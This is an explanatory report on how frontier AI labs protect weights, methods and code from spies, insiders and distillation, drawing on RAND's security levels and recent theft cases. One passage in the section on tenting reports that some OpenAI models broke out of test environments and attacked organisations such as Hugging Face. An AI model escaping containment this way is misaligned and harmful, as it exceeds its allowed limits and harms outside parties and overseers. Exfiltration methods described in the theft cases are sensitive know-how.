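# How frontier AI labs guard against spying, insider theft and distillation

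## What do frontier AI labs hold that others want to copy?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Their main products are large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images or sound, and write a reply. To make one, a lab gathers a huge amount of data, trains the model on it using thousands of specialised chips, and then trains it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Customers normally don't receive the model. They send requests over the internet, through a chat page or a programming interface (an API), and servers that the lab controls send back answers.

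A lab sells the use of a model that it has to keep hidden and that costs a great deal to make. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. In October 2026 Mint, reprinting a Wall Street Journal article, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each expected to seek a valuation above $1 trillion when they sold shares to the public. Much of that value lies in computer files and in what employees know.

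### What a thief could take, and what would still be missing

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. RAND built its 2024 study around weights because they condense everything expensive about training, namely the chips, the data and the researchers' improvements to the method. Reproducing the weights from scratch takes all of these, but someone who copies the file needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the structure of the network that the weights fill. RAND put the cost of that computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

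A thief who has the weights can use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and can retrain it for other purposes. The weights don't give the thief the ability to make the next model, though they may reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The stolen copy also doesn't get the developer's later improvements. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make copying easier to notice or block.

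Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build or train a model, have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers secrets ranging from network designs to ways of cleaning data and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. Such knowledge accounts for a large part of AI progress. According to the study, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab that kept a year of improvements to itself would in principle get about three times as much from the same chips as a rival without them.

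Some of these secrets are short enough to remember. Experts at the workshop behind the study said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A thief who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. Even a lab with efficient methods can spend heavily on hardware. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research, while outside analysts put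 its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

The study argues that certain insights are in some respects worth more than any single model, because their holder can apply them to successive generations of models. That seems true for a well-equipped rival but not for a group with no data centre, which would do better with the weights or would have to sell the insights to somebody who could use them. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other labs discover them independently.

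Source code overlaps with algorithmic secrets because it contains many of them in working form. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many to memorise, and a thief who has the code doesn't have to rebuild it from a description. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anybody there with access to the code could see the technical details underlying many company projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and was strengthening its defences. Code alone does not contain the trained weights, and a thief would still need the same chips to run it at full scale.

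Raw training data is less worth stealing than its importance to training might suggest. Labs often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, according to RAND, so a competitor can get much of it without stealing it. Labs more closely guard their knowledge of which data to keep, which to discard and in what proportions to mix the rest, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among the algorithmic insights. A thief with a stolen dataset would save the cost of collecting and preparing it but would still have to train a model.

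Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are a newer kind of asset. They are the working that a model writes before its answer. Another developer can use them as worked examples to teach a model how to get to an answer as well as what the answer is. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that access to such traces could lower the cost of building a competitor from a lab's outputs. As with any training data, the recipient needs their own model to train on the traces.

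Business plans can help a rival time a launch or a government prepare for a negotiation, even though they have no technical use. NDTV reports that a court filing in a pending American case alleges that an OpenAI engineer searched internal documents for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for the names of colleagues likely to meet its ministers. Randy Watt, who runs a threat-assessment firm, told the Wall Street Journal that spies may also want employees' personal secrets for blackmail. Blackmail could then give them access to the lab's other assets.

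### Three ways to lose them

An outsider can break in by exploiting a flaw in the lab's software, stealing a password, or compromising a supplier whose equipment or code the lab uses. RAND's 2024 study listed 38 methods of attack on model weights, ranging from exploiting outdated software to staging an armed raid on the building. Most of them are familiar to any security department.

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a lab's premises, systems or information, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. Insiders can take things out without breaking in, and may do so without intending theft. Employees talk at conferences, and they change jobs often, taking what they know with them. Others may act under bribery or blackmail, or may have applied for the job in order to steal. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic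 told investors in its stock-market filing that people seeking employment under false identities had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked approaches to people above every other kind of threat to algorithmic secrets.

Break-ins and insider theft can be hard to tell apart, because a hacker with an employee's credentials looks like that employee on the network. RAND therefore expected measures against insiders to help against outsiders as well.

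Anyone with a customer account can send a model questions, save the answers and train another model on them, without otherwise entering the lab's systems. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. It is unauthorised when it breaks the terms set by the teacher's developer, and accusers call this "illicit distillation" or a "distillation attack". In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of unauthorised distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

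People often call all this "stealing the model". To take one case, suppose a lab has just finished a model that is unusually good at writing software.

- A rival that copies the weights has that model. Given enough chips, it can have the model writing software in short order, exactly as well as the original does. It has not learned how to make a better one.
- A rival that hears about the training method from a departing researcher has nothing to run. It has to find the chips, assemble the data, and spend months on a training run that may fail. If the run works, the rival has a strong model of its own and a method that it can use again.
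- A rival that buys a million answers has a million pieces of text. They contain neither the weights nor the method. They can push a model that the rival already possesses towards behaving like the original, at least on the kinds of question that it thought to ask.

The defences differ because a lab can lock up weights and restrict who learns about a method, but its business depends on giving customers the model's answers.

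### Who wants them

OpenAI says it guards against attacks from insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Mint reports that OpenAI has also used training sessions to warn its staff about rival companies as well as state-sponsored spies, and that employees of Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings.

Criminal groups, competitors and states have different aims. A criminal group wants something to sell or hold to ransom. A competitor wants to close a gap in quality or cost. It finds know-how and training data at least as attractive as a finished model, which it could hardly sell under its own name. A state may want the capability itself for military or intelligence work, or it may want to help its own companies catch up. In the latter case, it can be hard to distinguish the state's role from the competitor's.

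States also have resources that the others lack, and their attacks are the hardest to count. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A short public record of thefts is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study provides the usual scale for how well a lab resists these people. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill, money, time and prior access, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

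| Level | Whom it aims to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers firing at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but real access |
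| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge |

Each security level demands much more than the one below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 covers routine espionage, meaning operations that the leading states can each mount more than a hundred times a year. RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, and it said in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

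RAND also lists the measures it would expect to find at each level, but stresses that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are based on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and the labs. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A lab's level is therefore best read as an informed estimate of which attackers it could stop.

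The scale also fits querying rather poorly, because its classes rank attackers by their ability to get past defences, and a customer who buys answers faces few defences. RAND did include distillation among its 38 methods, though, and SL3 calls for a limit on how many requests one set of credentials can make.

Later work has extended the 2024 scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five classes of attacker and add a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets, so a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the labs, focuses only on the top level, SL5. Its preliminary draft of March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers research, software, and the inputs and outputs of models as well as weights. It includes outputs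 because an adversary could use them to distil or reverse-engineer a model. The group wants labs to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The project's own page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of that level.

The American standards agency NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 on adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and was still collecting comments on parts of the work in 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that labs and data-centre operators must meanwhile either treat their systems like ordinary data centres or improvise.

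Without an agreed test, RAND's security levels have become the common shorthand. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* repeated the claim but noted that Reuters could not verify it. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. If the report is right, the two labs are roughly at the point where a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee would probably fail, but a standard operation by a leading intelligence service might well succeed.

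## What thefts and spying cases are on record?

Few cases of theft or spying at frontier labs have become public. A jury has convicted one former Google engineer, and prosecutors are pursuing a case against a former OpenAI engineer. The other public cases are lawsuits over employees who changed jobs, a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, and two 2026 break-ins that security firms carried out and disclosed. The OpenAI prosecution provides the most detail on how an insider might work, but nearly all of it comes from prosecutors and has not been tested at trial.

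### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in one of its San Francisco conference rooms. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, and charged him with illegally using an electronic device to intercept oral communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI fired him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty.

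Alfozan studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He was also a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. Prosecutors say he was not authorized to enter the conference room, which only executives and their assistants could book. As an employee, though, he could get into the building and use the AI tools that OpenAI gives its staff.

The recorder was a small circuit board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card. Amazon lists the model for $24. Prosecutors allege that somebody used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to capture audio and encrypt the memory card. An amateur could easily have afforded the equipment, but an outsider would also have needed a way to get it into the room.

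OpenAI found the device during a routine check, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of Financial Times reporting. According to a Justice Department press release quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*, the company estimated that someone had installed it two days earlier, on about 28 September. No camera covered the room at that point, but cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan nearby. OpenAI said it had used its own AI product to work out where the device came from and who had planted it. OpenAI did not respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for more information.

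By early October the room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan allegedly checking behind the television. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* includes a still from 5 October, captioned as showing him planting a hidden recording device. That would have to be a second device, since OpenAI had found the first one five days before. The Los Angeles Times, working from the complaint, reported only that he looked behind the television, so the public evidence for a second device is weak.

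Prosecutors also cite Alfozan's queries to OpenAI's internal tools. They allege that he asked one which rooms the company's leaders and outside partners would meet in. According to Antena 3, he also repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He allegedly looked up a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI's offices on 9 September and afterwards tried to find out what had happened there, including from internal messages.

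Alfozan might have had innocent reasons to be curious about a visit from his own government. He had talked on a podcast about eventually going home to work, and the Saudi communications minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco that month. Asking where the executives would sit is harder to explain innocently, at least if he then put a microphone in the room.

When the court unsealed the complaint on 13 October, it was unclear whether he had obtained anything. OpenAI had recovered no files from the memory card and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. On 23 November, prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Prosecutors said dozens were recordings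 of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, many of which involved discussions of "what may be trade secrets". He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and used AI to transcribe some of them. At least some recordings appeared to have been sent to the online storage service Dropbox. Prosecutors also said his phone contained a photograph of a confidential document that looked like a term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company. Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings in total, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

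It is unclear from these files how quickly OpenAI caught him. If the recorder was put in on 28 September, the security team found it within two days. But prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks, so either a recorder was in the room earlier and OpenAI missed it, or he was also recording in some other way. In either case, by the prosecutors' account, he had been recording for weeks before the security team found the recorder behind the television.

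The evidence so far for a Saudi government role is his contacts. Prosecutors say he was in touch with communications ministry officials, including the minister, in August and September. He also exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family, who told him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). He replied "100", apparently in agreement. A Reuters report in The Indian Express adds that a Saudi royal tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in the kingdom. These contacts would also fit a well-connected engineer looking for his next job, and they aren't evidence that he gave anyone a recording.

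His lawyers emphasise that gap. William Pernik, who represented him at first, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that his client had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia in advance. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), he objected that Alfozan's birthplace had attracted more attention than anything else in the case. By November David Rizk was representing Alfozan. In a filing on 20 November, the defence argued that Alfozan had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone. It also portrayed him as a tinkerer who got carried away by curiosity. Rizk claimed in a motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of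 Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. A few days later prosecutors described the recordings to the court, which considerably weakened the point about trade secrets but did much less to show that Alfozan was acting for a government.

The indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. It doesn't accuse him of stealing trade secrets or of economic espionage, which covers passing such secrets to a foreign government, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out. In law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Because the charge concerns the recording itself, a conviction would not settle whether OpenAI lost trade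 secrets or whether a state was involved. Prosecutors say they are still investigating, and they could add charges.

So far the courts have ruled only on whether Alfozan should be held in jail until trial. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release him in October. According to Focal News, Tse cited the Saudi government's offer to pay a "possibly limitless" part of his bail and its purchase of one-way tickets home for his wife and child. In November a district judge, Vince Chhabria, expressed concern about holding him unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release,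 and the court set a hearing for 3 December.

### Google's data-centre files

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology.

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, which gave him access to technical material about them. Prosecutors alleged that he took more than 500 files, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The files covered what prosecutors called "the building blocks" of the data centres where Google trained its AI models. To avoid detection, he allegedly copied the files' contents into the Notes application on his computer, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded these to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads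 ran from May 2022 to May 2023, according to the indictment as reported in *Китаец е задържан в Калифорния за кражба на технология на "Google"*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

While still employed at Google, he secretly worked for two AI start-ups in China, one of which he had founded. A Chinese firm was paying him $14,800 a month, according to a New York Times report summarised in SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). Investigators obtained a document in which he advertised his own company by citing his experience with Google's computing platform. "We just need to replicate and upgrade it," he wrote, and he promised a version of the platform suited to conditions in China.

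Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023, and an internal investigator questioned Ding. He allegedly replied that he had wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. Prosecutors say a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the building three times that week to make him seem to be at work. Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google soon learned that he had presented his company at an investor conference in China. The FBI searched his home and cloud account, then arrested him in March 2024, when the US Department of Justice announced the charges.

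Google said at the time that it had strict safeguards against theft and that it quickly referred the case to law enforcement after investigating. The referral may well have been quick, but Google found the theft about nineteen months after the first alleged upload and seven months after the last. By then, Ding had already been looking for investors. The disguise was also fairly crude. Ding had used a laptop and a note-taking application to move hundreds of confidential documents out of the company and into an account that Google itself hosted.

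The files covered the infrastructure for training models, so they would have been of little use to someone without a data centre. They could have saved a company building one years of trial and error, though nobody has shown publicly how much progress either start-up made with them.

Reuters says the theft was on behalf of China. The facts reported at his arrest are clearer evidence of commercial backing than of an order from Beijing, since he had a salary from one company and a stake in another. A verdict that he meant to help China would not by itself show who, if anyone, was directing him, because a person can steal to help a country's industry without being asked by an official.

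### Staff who move to a rival

Most employees who leave AI labs join a nearby competitor, and any dispute goes to a civil court. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs. It also reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar claim when it sued an engineer who had gone to OpenAI.

These accusations come from companies that compete for the same people. Such companies have reasons to sue besides getting their files back, since a lawsuit may discourage other engineers from leaving. But engineers do have access to confidential material, because they normally need it to do their jobs.

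Lawsuits of this kind probably involve only some of the information that leaves a lab. Copying a folder can leave a trace in a company's logs that its lawyers can use as evidence in court, but there is no such record of what a researcher remembers about how a training run worked. A lab that hires a rival's researcher gets that knowledge even if it doesn't want any documents.

### Break-ins from outside

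In 2023 an outside hacker got into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4, then its most advanced model. The public learned of the breach only in 2024. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, the messaging service its staff use to discuss their work. Those channels may still contain a good deal that a rival would like to read. The public doesn't know who the hacker was or how long they had access.

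When the intrusion happened, some employees were already warning managers about lax security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. The Indian Express reports that he shared it with some board members after the hack. The memo does not identify the hacker as Chinese.

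More is known about two break-ins in 2026, because the people responsible announced them. Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, said that in July three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the single repository that held most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI thanked the researchers for their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. It also said that the repository does not contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is stored separately.

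In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a milder account, saying the data included some business contact information and a set of basic user account records. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic said only what the data "included" and left open what else the intruders might have seen.

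Both firms reached material that a spy would want, though as far as is known, neither was spying for a rival. Hacktron did it with three people and a commercially available model. An SL3 system is meant to withstand a much larger team.

### Approaches to employees

Spies also try to get information by befriending employees. In training sessions, OpenAI has told staff about a stranger who kept turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground and making small talk with an OpenAI employee who was there as a parent. The stranger gradually began asking about the employee's work, and turned out to be a spy. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint describes this as one of the scenarios presented to staff, so it is uncertain whether it happened as told.

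Company leaders have also warned that outsiders might offer employees money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. Trainers illustrate seduction with a story about an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign intelligence service sends a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, and when he turns her down, it sends a red-haired woman and then a young man. OpenAI also asks staff to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case somebody has compromised the cleaners.

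Stories told in security training reflect what the security team worries about, but they aren't evidence of how often such things happen. The better-documented approaches are more ordinary. Anthropic has told investors about job applicants using false identities, and the royal who wrote to Alfozan appeared to be offering a job. Job offers are hard to police because staff at these companies receive them constantly and most are legitimate.

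### Patterns and gaps in the record

Everything known or alleged to have left a lab has been documents, code or conversation. None of the cases involves the weights of a frontier model, and no lab, court or government agency appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of that kind. One explanation is that labs protect weights better than anything else they own, and that such large files are hard to move unnoticed. Another is that people who can steal weights can also avoid getting caught. The public record fits both explanations equally well.

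The record also contains no case of a lab stopping an insider before any material had left. Monitoring eventually found both of the engineers whom prosecutors charged, but Ding had finished uploading by then, and if prosecutors are right, Alfozan had weeks of recordings at home. The record probably makes the labs look worse than they are, because cases reach court mainly when something has already gone wrong. When a security system blocks an employee's first attempt to upload material, the employee may get a warning or lose their job, and the public never hears about it.

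State involvement is alleged more often than it is proven. The clearest proven example in Silicon Valley comes from outside the AI labs. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he received a 42-month sentence. Prosecutors said at his trial that he had passed on private information about users associated with critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the Alfozan case, prosecutors have so far publicly described recordings and Saudi contacts, but no payment or delivery of information.

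This record leaves out undetected thefts. Randy Watt, the threat-assessment consultant, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". His firm sells security assessments and his number is a figure of speech, but he is probably right that more thefts happen than are caught. OpenAI found the recorder because it was a physical object that a routine check could turn up. Someone who photographs a screen at home or remembers a meeting leaves no device to find. The national security experts who told RAND about unpublicised state attacks could also count only those that somebody had noticed. The record also omits the distillation campaigns that labs have alleged.

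## How do labs limit what their own staff can see and carry out?

To steal a lab's secret, an insider has to get hired, reach the room or computer that holds it, open it, copy it and get the copy out, all without anyone noticing. Labs have controls at each step, and because a thief has to get past every control in the way, none of them needs to be perfect. But a thief who can skip a step also avoids its control, and stealing an idea can take fewer steps than stealing a file. Most of the public detail comes from unnamed people close to OpenAI and from Anthropic's own publications, so it describes the controls labs reportedly have rather than how well they work.

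### Locked rooms, tents and offline machines

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had overhauled its internal security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays the report, staff now needed a fingerprint scan to enter sensitive labs and could learn a project's details only if they were cleared for it. Internal systems could connect to the internet only with approval, and some machines had no connection to outside networks. OpenAI had also tightened staff vetting and was "aggressively" expanding its security teams, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

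The newspaper's sources said that DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025 had sped up this work. OpenAI said that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which anyone with a customer account can do remotely, so fingerprint scanners would not prevent it. But the episode may have convinced OpenAI's managers that rivals would go to some trouble to copy its work.

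A fingerprint scanner keeps people out of a room they aren't cleared to enter. A badge is less secure because it works for whoever carries it, and employees can lend or lose one. At Google, a colleague allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him, which a fingerprint scanner would have prevented. The scanner also gives the lab a more reliable record of who was in a room and when, but it doesn't stop a thief whom the lab has cleared to enter.

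Biometric checks reduce staff privacy. An employee can't replace leaked fingerprints the way they can replace a leaked password, so a lab that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services is a risky place to keep a database of them. A scanner can instead compare the finger with measurements stored on the employee's own card, which deals with the leak risk fairly well. Managers could also use the entry records to see who has been spending time with whom. Storing the measurements on cards doesn't prevent this, and the risk depends on how long the lab keeps the records and whom it allows to read them.

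OpenAI reportedly restricts a project's details to staff cleared for it, a practice it calls "information tenting". This keeps other staff from finding out what there is to steal. The Financial Times gave the example of o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name "Strawberry". The Decoder reports that staff working on Strawberry could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance. The restriction also covered code and data.

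Tenting leaves a spy with fewer people worth recruiting. Suppose 40 of a lab's 4,000 employees know how it trained a certain model. A spy who befriends a random employee has a 1% chance of finding one of them. If the method leaks, investigators can start with 40 people instead of 4,000.

This only works if the computer systems follow the same rules as the conversations, and at OpenAI they apparently didn't always. People who spoke to Reuters for an article carried by The Indian Express said that staff with access to the company's shared code repository could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, and that the company kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. The repository was so dense and complicated that some thieves may have been put off, but an AI agent can now sift through that much material for them. OpenAI says it has restricted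 access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed.

### What tenting costs

Researchers often make progress by noticing that a trick from one project solves a problem in another, and they can't do that if they don't know about the other project. One person told the Financial Times that with tenting at OpenAI, "you either had everything or nothing". City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* makes the more general point that locking down a model leaves fewer people who can improve it. Restrictions also make recruiting harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture partly because it attracts employees, many of whom come from universities where people discuss their work freely.

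A lab can make its tents less crude. The same person at OpenAI said that over time the company had told more people what they needed to know without telling them everything else. That helps, but whoever decides what people need to know has to guess in advance who outside the tent would have a useful idea, and the lab will never learn which ideas it missed by keeping people out.

Whether tents are worth the delay depends on the secret. A lab that works a tenth more slowly because of its tents loses about five weeks a year. That is probably too long a delay to protect a method that other labs would have discovered within a few weeks, as happens with some insights, but it is worthwhile for a method that would have given the lab a year's lead. Managers who are afraid of falling behind may not weigh this very carefully. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders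 "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Nuala O'Connor, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, attributes this to start-up culture and a widespread belief in technology companies that rules slow them down, according to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*.

Tenting can also make it harder for employees to warn about dangers. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report that two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. Some of OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

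The two employees could complain because they knew how the tests worked. Under strict tenting, perhaps only the people running the tests would have known this, and they would have been under the most pressure to finish on time. A small tent also makes a complaint easier to trace. If twelve people have opened a document and its contents reach a journalist or a regulator, the lab has only twelve suspects, and its access records may narrow the list.

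A lab can reduce this problem by clearing safety reviewers to enter every tent and by giving staff a protected way to reach the board or a regulator. It can probably keep its training methods secret and still be open about what a model did in a test, because a warning about dangerous behaviour rarely has to include the training method. But a reporting channel that ends with the executives who set the release date is a poor substitute for colleagues who can see the problem for themselves. The two OpenAI employees could reach people in charge, and by their account it changed nothing.

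### Machines that cannot reach the internet

Refusing internet connections by default is meant to stop a thief from sending the copy out. An ordinary office computer can usually connect to any website the company hasn't blocked, so a thief needs only one site that the company overlooked. Under OpenAI's reported rule, the computer can connect only to approved destinations, so the thief has to find one that will accept the stolen data. That isn't always difficult. Ding allegedly uploaded his files to a personal Google Cloud account, and a company whose staff use a cloud service every day might well have approved connections to it.

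An air gap is a stricter measure. The machine has no link to any outside network, so a thief has to carry the data out by hand. But a memory card about the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the lab also needs rules about what staff can plug into the machines and take home.

OpenAI has since extended some of these measures. Constantin, citing a later Financial Times article, reports that by November 2026 its offices had turnstiles and "tented spaces", with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas under different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has an entire building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

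OpenAI also restructured its research computers after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes putting models in sandboxes that restrict what they can do, isolating the work from the underlying computers, and cutting whole clusters off from the internet. These measures are meant to contain the models, but they should also hinder a dishonest employee, who couldn't use the internet to send data out of a disconnected cluster. Researchers presumably still have some way to bring code in and take results out, since their work requires it, and an insider would try that way first.

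### Two people to open the weights

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, describes the company's controls in some detail. AI Safety Level 3 is part of Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's security levels. The company said it had added more than 100 security controls, with a focus on protecting model weights.

To open the file containing the model's weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason, and have a second person approve the request when they make it. Access expires automatically after a limited time. A hacker who has stolen an employee's password still lacks the key and the second person's approval, and a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Because few people have access at any moment, the security team has fewer events to check, and each comes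 with a stated reason.

Two-person authorisation depends on how carefully the second person checks each request. Somebody who gets twenty requests a day from colleagues they like will probably start approving them out of habit. Even a careful approver can't do much to stop an engineer who has a real reason to work with the weights but also plans to steal them, because the engineer can give a true reason that justifies approval.

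Anthropic distinguished a "basic" insider, who has no access to systems that process model weights, from a "sophisticated" one, who has standing access or can request it for a limited time. It designed its 2025 standard to stop basic insiders and left sophisticated insiders and state-compromised employees out of scope. The excluded people have the best opportunity to steal the weights, although the controls would still hinder them. Anthropic said it would continue to improve its protection against them.

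A programmer might bypass the authorisation system by changing the software that enforces it. To prevent this, Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code for its model weights and security systems. Programmers must sign every change cryptographically, which shows who made it, and specific teams are responsible for the critical parts. The company uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

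Anthropic also allows staff laptops to run only programs on an approved list, a control called binary allowlisting. This blocks copying that requires a special tool, and it stops much of the malware that an outsider might plant. It is less useful against an employee who copies data with ordinary programs, such as the Notes application that Ding allegedly used, which would be on almost any approved list.

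### Protecting weights while they are in use

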